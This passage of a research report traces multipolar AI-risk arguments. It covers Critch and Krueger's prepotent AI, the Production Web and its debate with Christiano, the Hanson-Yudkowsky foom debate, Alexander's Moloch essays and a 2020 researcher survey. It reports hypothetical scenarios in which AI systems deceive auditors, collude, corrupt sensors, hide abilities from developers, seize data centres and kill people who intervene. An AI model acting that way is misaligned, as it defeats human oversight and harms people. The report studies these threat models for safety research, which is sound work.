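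Christiano also wrote that none of his concerns was new. He described Part II as a case of "optimization daemons", an existing term for goal-directed processes that arise inside a search for something else. One reader complained that he gave no links to earlier work, which makes it hard to trace what he took from whom. His mechanism differs from Hanson's and Bostrom's, in which competition would change which kinds of mind filled the world even if emulations did exactly what they had agreed to do. In Christiano's story, machines that did what their operators wanted would remove the cause of Part II, and the strategy-stealing assumption suggests that people could then roughly keep their share of influence. Andrew Critch later disputed whether obedient machines would be enough.

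## Critch and Krueger on failures with many stakeholders, 2020 and 2021

Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of the Mila institute in Montreal doubted that obedient AI systems would be enough to keep people in control of the future. Many people and companies would each have an obedient system, and nobody would be in charge of what the systems did together.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked how each of 29 directions for technical research might lower or raise the risk of human extinction, without trying to show that extinction was likely. They chose extinction over vaguer kinds of catastrophe because people can more easily agree on what it means, though they left open whether a world populated only by Hanson's emulations would count as human survival. Their subject is narrower than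 Bostrom's, since he would have called a future of busy, unconscious machines a disaster even if some humans lived on in it.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of humans could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. The oil industry, for example, isn't prepotent, since people could shut it down if they all wanted to.

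Critch and Krueger did not base prepotence on Bostrom's idea of superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field, because a narrower ability might be enough. An AI could be prepotent if it out-researched all human scientists and engineers, copied itself faster than people could respond, or persuaded nations to give up their resources. Similarly, a virus can kill an intelligent animal by multiplying faster than the immune system can react. They also used "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-makers, whether or not anyone designed them to work together, so an economy of machines can be prepotent even if no single company in it is.

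Critch and Krueger expected prepotent AI to kill everyone unless its makers took great care, and said they could not tell how much care would be enough. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would not support human life, so a technology that changed the planet without regard for people would probably make it uninhabitable for them. Critch and Krueger compared such a technology to a planet picked at random. The comparison is a poor guide to AI that people deliberately build and buy, because buyers will object early to machines that damage the air they breathe.

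### Why one obedient system doesn't settle the matter

Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation and classify it by the number of people and the number of systems, in that order. One person with one assistant is single/single delegation. A firm running a fleet of delivery robots would be single/multi, provided the firm is united enough for the robots to treat it as one person. Several governments sharing a forecasting system would be multi/single, and a stock market full of rival trading programs is multi/multi.

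Technical research on AI safety had mostly dealt with the single/single case. Critch and Krueger thought that case wouldn't last, a prediction they called the multiplicity thesis. Suppose a laboratory builds a powerful system that does exactly what the laboratory wants. Its founders may fall out over how to use it, perhaps because they never expected to succeed and so never discussed it. Outsiders will want a share of control. The laboratory can make money by selling copies, and rivals who see what the system can do will try to build their own.

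The world would then contain many systems obeying different users, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for such a collection to be aligned. Each system might serve its own user well while the combined result pleased nobody. Critch and Krueger cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which the trading programs of competing firms caused together. They also cite successful coordination, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They don't predict which kind of case AI will resemble, but recommend preparing for the bad one. Speed is part of the difference between the examples. Governments signed the protocol fourteen years after scientists discovered the problem, and they might not have that long to respond to problems caused by fast machines.

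Critch and Krueger concluded that progress on single/single delegation could do harm. A laboratory that trusts its system to obey may release it sooner, and many powerful systems could then be in use before anyone has worked out how they will interact. Critch and Krueger accepted that research on one obedient system would help later research on many. Whether the harm from early release outweighs this benefit depends on how much alignment research speeds up release, which they did not estimate.

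### Extinction without a culprit

Critch and Krueger classified the ways deadly prepotent AI might arrive by asking about its developers. A single responsible team might fail to see how powerful or how dangerous its system was, lose control of it, or release it on purpose. They called cases where no single team is responsible "uncoordinated development". Suppose one group runs a powerful system that manages machine-learning projects but lacks some crucial ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies that ability. The system finds the algorithm, uses it and becomes prepotent. Some members of both groups might have foreseen this and continued anyway, much as countries continue to emit carbon.

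Economic displacement is their main example of how such a case could build up slowly. Idealistic founders might set up the first autonomous corporations to make finance or supply chains more transparent. Others might follow in manufacturing, and eventually in mining, oil drilling and forestry, which would supply the rest with raw materials. Once these corporations could sustain and expand an economy without people, humans would have nothing to trade for their own survival. Nobody would have decided to build this machine economy, but as a whole it would be prepotent, and its waste or use of resources could make the Earth uninhabitable.

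Humans lose their wages in Hanson's scenario too, but they own shares and land, so they can keep paying for what they need. Critch and Krueger instead suppose that autonomous corporations have outcompeted and replaced all human institutions. They don't explain how people lose control of companies that legally belong to them. Critch's later stories include some of the missing steps, and his dispute with Christiano was largely about whether they include enough.

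### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

Critch followed the report with two long posts on LessWrong. The first, from November 2020, compared research areas but gave no concrete stories of extinction. The second, from March 2021, was *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch 2021). It told several such stories and introduced the robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), a process that tends to play out the same way whichever agents carry out which steps.

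Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. The people in front choose the route, but they may change along the way, so the process is agnostic about who leads. He adds that someone who wants to keep one member of the group away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

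Critch suspected that some paths to extinction are similar. Correcting or shutting down one AI system or company might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them operate. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had helped with the concept, commented that the term suits cases where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms. One would then ask whether the market has monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators.

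### The Production Web

In the first version of Critch's main story, competing technology companies sell software that analyses a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and resolve conflicts. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another and with new factories whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the Production Web. Within a few years, most of its companies have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

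At this stage people are better off than before, because goods are very cheap. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. The courts can't help either, because competition cases depend on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies no longer need to keep people content, and they gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

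Critch then varies who does what in the story, but every version ends the same way. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business, while governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must follow or lose importance. Bostrom's bloc faced the same problem when it taxed outsourcing.

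The fastest version begins with software organisations that negotiate deals and take their share in a digital currency. Five exist after a month and dozens after two. They buy computing power to improve their bargaining, and some run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies when doing so helps their own deals. They win people over with free houses and give many homeowners free cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. At the start of the second year, three of them begin to cover the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out, so their number could grow sixfold every day.

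Critch argues that the same competitive pressure to produce drives all the versions, and that it works as a control loop. A control loop detects departures from some state and corrects them, as a thermostat does when a room gets cold. A company that automates too little loses business until it catches up or disappears. An observer who notices the loop can predict that human control will shrink, even without knowing which jobs will go first.

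One way to address the loop is to focus on the agents and try to give each of them a strong preference against harming people. Another is to focus on the process, by trying to lower the pressure to produce and looking for more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch thought both approaches were valuable and arguably necessary.

Critch wrote the same ending for every variant, so the variants aren't evidence that the process is robust. One reader asked for a study of a single real process of this kind, with evidence that it exists. A later reviewer considered the post one of the most important ever written on AI risk, but was not convinced by its assumption that a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient practice, because big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. Slow adoption would only delay the outcome, but customers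 could prevent it if they cared more about avoiding automated companies than about low prices.

### Where the argument needs selection

Critch mentions selection only near the end of the post. A singleton could also build factories that build factories, but he thinks such factories are more likely in a multipolar world, where competition would be "selecting for agents" that produce things faster. The spread of the management software also meets Lewontin's conditions, if imitation counts as inheritance, as it did for Alchian. Companies differ in how much they automate, the more automated ones do better, and others copy them.

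Much of the argument does not depend on selection. A board that expects to fall behind may automate before any rival has beaten it, just as the leaders of Bostrom's bloc might drop a burdensome policy in advance. The damage to air and water is a side effect of production on a huge scale, regardless of how the producers came to dominate.

Critch's war stories are about two countries that each build AI to watch the other's weapons and deter an attack, with no population of competitors that grows or shrinks. In one version, each system automatically retaliates with everything it has. In the other, people watch the screens under public orders to retaliate just as fully. In both versions, a system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. The malfunction is fatal only because both countries answer great threats with great threats, though Critch accepted that one could call this an accident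 and that better detectors would make it less likely. He thought a slow war would give people more chances to make peace, but that it could also end in extinction if each side kept building deadlier robots.

A selection argument is only one way to explain why a process is robust. Competition keeps the Production Web going, but mutual fear sustains the arrangement that ends in a flash war.

### Would the owners let it happen?

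Several readers thought that Critch had described ordinary misalignment. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, pointed out that the AI systems in the story don't serve their owners' goals. Christiano asked how a company aligned with its shareholders could come to pursue production for its own sake. He argued that such a company would automate, trade and invest as fast as any other, but would still hold its resources on the shareholders' behalf. If they ran short of food and oxygen, it would work as hard to secure both as it had to build factories. Long before that, its AI chief executive would have told the board where things were heading.

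Critch's best reply was a story about a company board that oversees an AI chief executive. The directors meet the AI regularly and correct its course, but the meetings make the company sluggish, so they tell it to act without them. The AI may warn them that its decisions will then suit them less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every company's board wishes the others would stop giving up oversight in this way, but no board can arrange a deal, and competition law gets in the way. The AI has followed instructions throughout, and in Critch's view the failure was in the bargaining among the owners.

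Christiano answered that such a machine is a central example of misalignment, because if it does good things only when people can check, and understands that its other actions lead to their deaths, it isn't trying to do what they want. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1. 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. But this arithmetic applies only if every flaw compounds the one before and nobody repairs them, and a system trying to help would look for its own mistakes.

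They also disagreed about how much it would cost to keep human values. Christiano thought the cost would be tiny. He gave the example of a person who saves 95% of their income while the economy as a whole saves 99%, and said that person's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the fall is only about 31%, so he understated his own case. Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but thought that in the early years companies that sought only power could quickly outcompete the rest.

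If waiting for human approval halves a company's growth rate, the company will have grown only 100-fold by the time its rivals have grown 10,000-fold, and its size relative to theirs will have fallen to a hundredth of what it was. Such a delay would be ruinous, while the cost of feeding people would hardly matter. Christiano argued that an aligned company needn't wait. It could gather resources in much the same way as its rivals and still let its shareholders decide how to use them. How far alignment would set a company back therefore depends on whether machines stay aligned without regular correction.

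Critch also made an argument about two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture in one of them puts efficiency first, and the subculture's companies make the whole culture more productive. By the time the culture's leaders notice, they have little power to stop the subculture, and the rival culture lets a similar one grow to keep up. The two subcultures then work together better than their host cultures do, because a simple goal such as production is easier to agree on than a complicated one such as a good human life.

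Christiano asked why the companies would work together. If an American widget maker gave its methods to Chinese competitors, it would lose money, and competition would select against it. If it sold the methods at the best price, it would be doing what the United States wanted. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less when both gained. This doesn't explain why such deals would leave out the humans who own the monopolies, though Critch may be right that the deals would happen. Critch promised to develop the idea in a later post, and the exchange ended without agreement.

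Carl Shulman thought a handful of governments could force a slowdown if their AI advisers were honest enough to say that everyone was about to die. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about 40% of the world's output. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than extinction, and they have so far avoided a nuclear war with one another. He allowed that they might lose the ability to force a slowdown if AI let tiny firms or countries match them before they could block it. In a partial concession to Critch, he considered competition the main reason people would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

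Another reader described a flash war in which honest machines that are bad at bargaining advise their leaders to make hair-trigger threats, and the threats start a war. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand nuclear weapons to systems so poor at forecasting their own failure. The reader answered that leaders might see the systems do well at other tasks and assume they were good at this one too. This is a more convincing case of disaster with obedient machines than the Production Web, because it requires incompetence and haste but no change in the machines' goals.

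Critch gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other to extinction in this way during this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. In his interview with Filan later that year, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation. Their estimates measure different things, but both men took the danger seriously. They disagreed about its cause, and so about what researchers should work on.

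### A story in which people keep checking

A week after Critch's post, Christiano (2021) told a similar story in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* but gave a different diagnosis. AI systems run factories, invest money, and design weapons and new AI systems, and eventually people can judge them only by results. Some of the early results are false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent earnings. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted communications make everything look fine.

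People correct each of these failures. They penalise frauds discovered later, audit the auditors and install more cameras, and for years the measures work. Nobody can halt the process alone without becoming militarily irrelevant, but life is good and the harm is hard to see. Eventually machines also build and maintain the sensors, and all the machines really aim to ensure that nobody ever reports a problem. They then break into the cameras, seize the data centres, replace the training data with perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

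Christiano insisted that every machine in this story is misaligned, and that none of them is trying to help people but failing because of how the machines interact. Particular systems put the vulnerabilities in the sensors, knowing that their owners wouldn't want them there. Competition still matters because it keeps people from stopping. In the story, society is more competent than Christiano expected the real one to be, alignment is somewhat harder, and the timetable of about three years is a little faster than he thought likely. He expected that people with much more time would solve the problem.

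In Critch's account, the board gives up its checks under competitive pressure, whereas Christiano's characters keep checking until the checks are worthless. One reader suggested that the two really disagreed about whether constant vigilance can work. If a few people can correct a system in a couple of days, reducing competitive pressure might be enough to get companies to do it. If correcting a system is nearly as hard as training it, reducing the pressure won't help much, and someone has to work out how to build a better system.

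Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories in his alignment research newsletter, thought each required failures of both alignment and coordination, and that greatly reducing either would make the story implausible. He guessed that technical researchers would do more good by working on alignment, but thought it mattered more which problem interested them. Critch agreed that both failures were necessary and that researchers' interests were important. He said he only wanted more newcomers to work on cooperation, and had never wanted alignment researchers to stop.

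Shah's assessment fits the Production Web well. In the story, Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque and come from training during the early boom, and in the comments he accepted the word "misaligned" for them. That supports Christiano's view that the companies are not an example of obedient machines. But the objection applies only to people whom somebody's AI is trying to help. A company that served its shareholders perfectly could still ruin everyone else if the shareholders didn't mind and no government stepped in. Critch's list of earlier work includes an example of this from Katja Grace, in which an AI gives a businessman called Bob a great business, and in exchange values that nobody else shares determine the future.

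### The forerunners Critch names

Critch does not present his idea as new. He credits research by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues on companies that cut safety standards to win a race, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, a 2017 book about how societies get stuck in bad arrangements. He also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are normal in tightly coupled systems. He cites Scott Alexander's essays, the concept of structural risk, and the economic displacement described in his own report with Krueger. His example of a good robust process is a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for private regulators to compete at controlling AI.

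The list omits Hanson, Bostrom and Christiano's 2019 post. Other works connect Critch to both Hanson and Bostrom. Alexander had responded at length to Bostrom's fear of a world without conscious minds, and Critch and Krueger cite *Superintelligence* and *The Age of Em*. They trace the idea that machines might take control to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected this to happen at some stage. This is good evidence that Critch inherited the general worry, but it doesn't show that he took the Production Web from Hanson's or Bostrom's economics.

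Readers added other precedents. Kaj Sotala pointed to a 2015 paper in which he and Roman Yampolskiy argued that rivals in business and war might have little choice but to hand more and more control to AI. Another reader noticed a strong resemblance to *Autofac*, Philip K. Dick's 1955 story about self-running factories. Critch hadn't read it, but added a reference to it. The later reviewer thought Eric Drexler had already made the basic point about structure, but in a report too hard to read for anyone to care. Critch had evidently given a memorable form to an idea that several people had reached separately.

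### Critch and Krueger's answers to the five questions

Companies vary in how much they automate, and countries in how strictly they regulate. Competitors copy software and ways of doing business, and laboratories reproduce one another's systems. Selection comes mainly from the market, then from rivalry between states. Critch and Krueger also warned, much as Christiano had, that selection among AI systems might favour those that hide dangerous abilities from their developers, but little of their argument depends on this.

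Critch gave no growth rates for companies that automate more than their rivals. In his slower stories, replacing human workers takes years and reaching extinction takes an unstated time, while in the fastest, factories are spreading across the Earth at the start of the second year. He said he took no position on how fast events could really move, and thought the same processes could arise at any speed.

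The proposed remedies are mostly agreements. Critch and Krueger wanted ways to keep humans economically relevant, and tools that let many people oversee AI together. In 2021 Critch added research on bargaining, fairness and transparency among AI systems and the institutions that use them. Kosoy thought obedient AI systems could do much of this research. Shulman agreed, and added that the more important coordination problems seemed to come earlier, between humans still developing the technology.

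These remedies address selection among firms and states, the problem that had led Bostrom to call for a singleton. Critch hoped that companies and countries could reach agreements without a singleton, though a strong enough agreement would count as one by Bostrom's definition. Bostrom's 2004 paper already contained the premise that competition can defeat people even when their machines obey them. Critch and Krueger turned that premise into a research programme for computer scientists, and both continued it after 2022. Krueger co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

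## How widely the multipolar view was held before 2022

Critch could list many forerunners of his 2021 stories, but that doesn't tell us how many people working on AI risk agreed with them. The number also depends on which belief we count. Someone who expects several powers with advanced AI to compete may, for example, fear a war between two states rather than harm from selection. Others may accept that open competition would erode human values but expect a singleton to form first.

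### One winner and no population

The best-known rival to the multipolar view was the idea that a single AI project would leave everyone else behind. Hanson debated this with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. They later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for sudden, runaway improvement.

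Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next, and so quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. There would then be one winner and no population of rivals for selection to act on. Competition could return only if the winner split into parts that developed differently, a possibility Yudkowsky mentioned in passing.

Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, that repeatedly uses its tools to improve those same tools and keeps the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked why anyone who would doubt UberTool's business plan should believe the same story about a small team of AI minds. His real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along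 with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in a race gets ahead of the rest. The lead shrinks when rivals can copy the leader's ideas, share its standards or supply things it needs. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson thought the difference arose mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. He thought this feedback explained why human brains took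 over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

A calculation made for this report shows why the shape of growth matters so much. Suppose two projects start with abilities of 1 and 0.9. If each improves in proportion to its ability, the leader stays 11% ahead forever, and there are still two competitors. If each improves in proportion to the square of its ability, the leader passes 1,000 while the other is still below 9, which leaves effectively one competitor. Leaks would narrow the gap in the second case, because the follower could copy discoveries instead of making them.

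Hanson had some support from outside the debate. When the book came out, an Econlib blogger agreed with him that superintelligence, if it came, would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson considered it plausible at all. Agreement like this is evidence that more people expected a multipolar future, but not that more people worried about one.

### Yudkowsky's own selection argument

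Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's forecast, but he accepted a selection argument about what would happen if it came true. In *Singletons Rule OK*, a post from 30 November 2008, he wrote that in a universe full of powerful agents with no central authority, the agents would spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence. Without a common system of property rights, they would race for unclaimed matter and energy, and most would degenerate into "rapacious hardscrapple frontier replicators". He took this description from Hanson's 1998 paper on colonising space, which Bostrom had also used in 2004.

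Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky treated the danger as a reason to want a well-designed singleton. Hanson replied that he could see why people might want one if they could choose what kind they got, but he was wary of the total war that creating it might require. Yudkowsky said he had never mentioned war. James Miller, who contributed a guest post to the debate, suggested that Hanson was talking about the years after the first emulations and Yudkowsky about a later time, so a long multipolar era could come first.

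Readers of the post added an argument on each side. One reader argued that a singleton can dissolve itself if people change their minds, whereas nobody can recall a wave of replicators already spreading through space. This argument favours a singleton only if the singleton remains willing to dissolve.

Another reader doubted that evolution would have time to do much, because a population needs few doublings to fill the reachable universe. Starting from one star, about 73 doublings are enough to reach 10²² stars. If one type completes 5% more doublings than another, its odds improve by a factor of about 12.5, which would raise a 1% share to only 11%. But this calculation includes only one doubling per wave of settlement. Digital minds could copy themselves many times around a single star before any left for the next, and selection would act on them throughout.

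### Small signs of interest, 2015 and 2016

Most of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about a single dominant AI, and only one chapter is about multipolar outcomes. Katja Grace told her reading group in January 2015 that this emphasis probably didn't reflect a wider consensus that a singleton was more likely or more important. She called Hanson perhaps the loudest advocate of the view that multipolar outcomes were more likely. Her judgement is useful because she knew the people involved, but she had not counted how many held each view. Hanson had raised the subject in 1994, and if he was still its loudest advocate in 2015, there may not have been many others.

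The same month, AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped found, held a workshop on multipolar AI with Hanson. It then published a list of research projects that participants suggested. The participants thought the question worth discussing for a day, but they may not have thought the scenario likely.

In May 2015 Hanson asked the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, to fund a three-year study of a multipolar scenario in which AI comes from a steady accumulation of software tools instead of from emulations. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, later funded the study. George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary* put the cost to Open Philanthropy at $264,525 for the three years from May 2016.

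In the proposal, Hanson wrote that nobody had deliberately funded his earlier work on emulations and that he knew of no one else who seemed inclined to take up the new project. Applicants have a reason to describe their subject as neglected, but the field was small, so the funder could easily have checked his claims. The grant shows only that a funder wanted to know more about the scenario.

### Scott Alexander's two essays

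Many more people probably read the selection argument on Scott Alexander's blog than in the academic work. His *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) uses Moloch, a god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, as a name for the way competition can force everyone into outcomes nobody wants.

One of its examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out all the profit. A filter costs $300 a month and removes one farm's waste. If everyone uses one, each farm earns $700. A farmer who then switches off the filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Since every farmer gains by doing the same, the lake fills with waste and nobody earns anything.

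So far, the farmers' choices explain the outcome without any selection. Selection would enter once 700 farms have switched off their filters, because the farms that still use them then earn nothing, while the polluters earn $300. Even farmers who will never pollute then go out of business, leaving only the polluters.

Alexander gave the most popular statement of the selection argument before 2022. He generalised from many examples that when people compete for one thing, those who sacrifice some other value to get more of it do better, and those who refuse are gradually replaced. He thought things were not worse because there are sometimes spare resources, people have physical limits, firms still have to please customers and workers, and people can coordinate. He feared that technology would weaken most of these protections. He drew on Hanson's "dreamtime" and Bostrom's "Disneyland without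 children", and his remedy was a singleton, a superintelligence with human values that would take charge of the competition.

Alexander returned to the subject in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), soon after he reviewed *The Age of Em*. He asked whether an economy could lose its connection to human wants entirely. A mining company could sell iron to a robot maker and buy robots with the proceeds, and algorithms could replace human managers and investors. The companies could keep growing without human customers. Critch, who cited Alexander's essays, later gave his Production Web much the same structure.

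### A wider range of worries by 2019

In January 2019, after returning from a conference on the future of AI, the AI researcher Richard Ngo listed the reasons people there had given for their concern. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) contains at least six arguments, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest. Ngo had previously thought of them as parts of a single idea.

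*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) described how this variety arose. The argument in *Superintelligence* relied on a sudden jump in AI ability. Without the jump, one AI could hardly gain a decisive lead over all the others, and people could learn to align AI by trial and error. Christiano and Grace had since dropped the assumption of a jump but still worried about alignment.

By 2019, others had put forward risks unrelated to alignment. Adamczewski listed misuse, war between great powers, and "value erosion from competition". The last is the argument about selection among firms and states. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on the governance of AI, later described it as the spread of countries, companies or AIs with bad values because they outcompete the rest. Adamczewski considered these three risks rarely existential in scale and found that their advocates had worked them out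 in less detail than the older argument.

Rohin Shah agreed when he summarised the piece for his newsletter. He couldn't see why competition eroding values would be a problem specific to AI, and he had no idea how likely it was. Shah read more of this literature than almost anyone, so his uncertainty suggests that no alignment researcher had yet defended the selection argument thoroughly.

The shift may also have come partly from a change in who took part in the discussion. One reader of Adamczewski's piece suggested that people in 2010 had surely worried about bad people using AI, but were not yet part of the community discussing AI risk. Another thought many people who worked on sudden takeoff had always considered it less than 50% likely, and prepared for it because so much was at stake. If so, the amount written about one dominant AI would overstate how many people expected it.

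Christiano, for example, held a divided view. Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano had taken over the case for gradual progress from Hanson, as machine learning advanced and brain emulation did not. But he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

In the same year, Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure* (2019) gave the multipolar view a vocabulary that people in government could use. They argued that most discussion focused on misuse and malfunctions, and used the term "structural risk" for the danger that a technology changes the situation in which everyone makes decisions. For instance, better sensors and data analysis might let one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles. The second country would then have a reason to strike early in a crisis, even though nobody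 had misused the technology and nothing had malfunctioned.

Selection can be a source of structural risk, but neither the missile example nor Critch's war stories depend on it. The success of the phrase "structural risk" is therefore good evidence that people took multipolar scenarios seriously, but weak evidence that they accepted the selection argument.

### What 75 researchers thought in 2020

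*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is the closest thing to a count of how many people held the multipolar view. The survey went to 135 researchers in August 2020, most of them at leading organisations for AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then estimated the probability that each of five scenarios, or something else, had been the cause.

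The survey described most of its scenarios clearly enough for a reader to sort them by the number of competing powers or by the role of selection, though it did not do so itself.

| Scenario in the survey | Multipolar? | Does selection drive it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence": one hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | No | No |
| Christiano's Part II: several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically | Yes | Yes, during training |
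| Christiano's Part I: AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about | Yes, in Christiano's version | Partly, among tactics |
| War: AI helps to cause or worsen a war between humans | Yes | No |
| Misuse: one or more actors deliberately cause a catastrophe with AI | Either | No |

None of the five scenarios was a clear favourite. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of them, and 20% for "other scenarios". The average was between 15% and 18% for each of the five, and 25% for "other scenarios". The averages for the three multipolar scenarios add up to roughly half of the total, about three times the average for the single dominant AI. This sum is approximate, because respondents were asked to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour.

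By 2020, the multipolar view was not a minority position among these researchers. It had also gained support, since 69% said they now gave the "Superintelligence" scenario a lower probability than in their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that these respondents had not necessarily come to doubt a fast takeoff and might only have learned of other disasters that could happen first.

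The selection argument was much less prominent in the survey. None of the five options described firms, states or AI agents that lose their human values because the most competitive ones spread. Part II involves selection, but within a training process. Anyone who feared the wages in Hanson's scenario, the outsourcers in Bostrom's or the displacement that Critch and Krueger had described that year would have had to choose "other scenarios". Some respondents explained in comments what they meant by that option. Most of the scenarios they described had no public write-up, so those can't have been Hanson's or Bostrom's. The survey used its five options because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions, so the omission of selection among firms and states is evidence that the idea had a low profile.

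The survey's results don't represent the views of AI researchers in general, because people who thought AI risk was nonsense rarely worked at these organisations. Its definition of a catastrophe was also very broad. One reader noticed that it covered a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. The authors replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so, and advised readers to treat the numbers with caution. They also regretted the label "Superintelligence", since Bostrom's book describes many scenarios, including multipolar ones.

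The averages were similar, but respondents disagreed sharply. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less. Answers for "Superintelligence" differed from the average by 13 percentage points on average. That figure would have been about 28 if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0, for a random guess, to 6.

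Alexander saw the unpublished full results and described them in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. People who worked on policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, and technical researchers worried more about AI with the wrong goals, but the groups differed by only around five percentage points. The median respondent put the chance of any AI catastrophe at about 10%. Combined with the share for multipolar scenarios, this suggests a typical estimate of around 5% for a multipolar catastrophe. Most of these researchers would have called such an outcome unlikely, even though they considered it at least as likely as the classic story.

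### Back towards the single system in 2022

Ramana Kumar's short post *Intelligence or Evolution?* (October 2021) described the option missing from the survey. It contrasted two ways people could lose control of the future. A very capable planner might pursue the wrong goals, or competition among things that copy themselves might continue with nobody steering it. Yudkowsky's two fears in 2008 differed in the same way, which suggests that thirteen years of discussion had not made the contrast familiar.

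Most of the attention soon went to power-seeking AI. In November 2022, DeepMind's AGI safety team reviewed ten written accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. Eight described AI systems that seek power. Only the other two, Critch's Production Web and Christiano's Part I, described a catastrophe caused by the interaction of many systems. All six accounts that first appeared in 2022 were about power-seeking, as was the account the team itself agreed on. New writing alone would have suggested that the multipolar view was losing ground just before its revival.

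However, a power-seeking scenario doesn't have to end with a single winner. The eight included Christiano's Part II, which involves many AIs, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put less weight than some earlier writers on one actor coming to dominate the world. The review also covered only popular accounts in which the main problem is technical. This excluded Hanson's and Bostrom's scenarios, where values disappear even if every machine works as intended.

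In the discussion of the review, one reader thought the selection argument was the simplest explanation of how AI might come to seek power. If companies use large numbers of AIs to make money, the ones that deceive people in ways that gain power will tend to make more money, and companies will keep and copy them. This could happen without any AI planning it. Another participant accepted that this could end in catastrophe under the wrong social conditions. But one of the reviewers guessed that, if misaligned AI did cause a catastrophe, the odds were about 20 to 1 that the AI would have deceived people explicitly. That leaves about 5% for every other kind of misalignment, including the kind that arises from market selection alone.

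## Hendrycks's 2023 argument that natural selection favours AI

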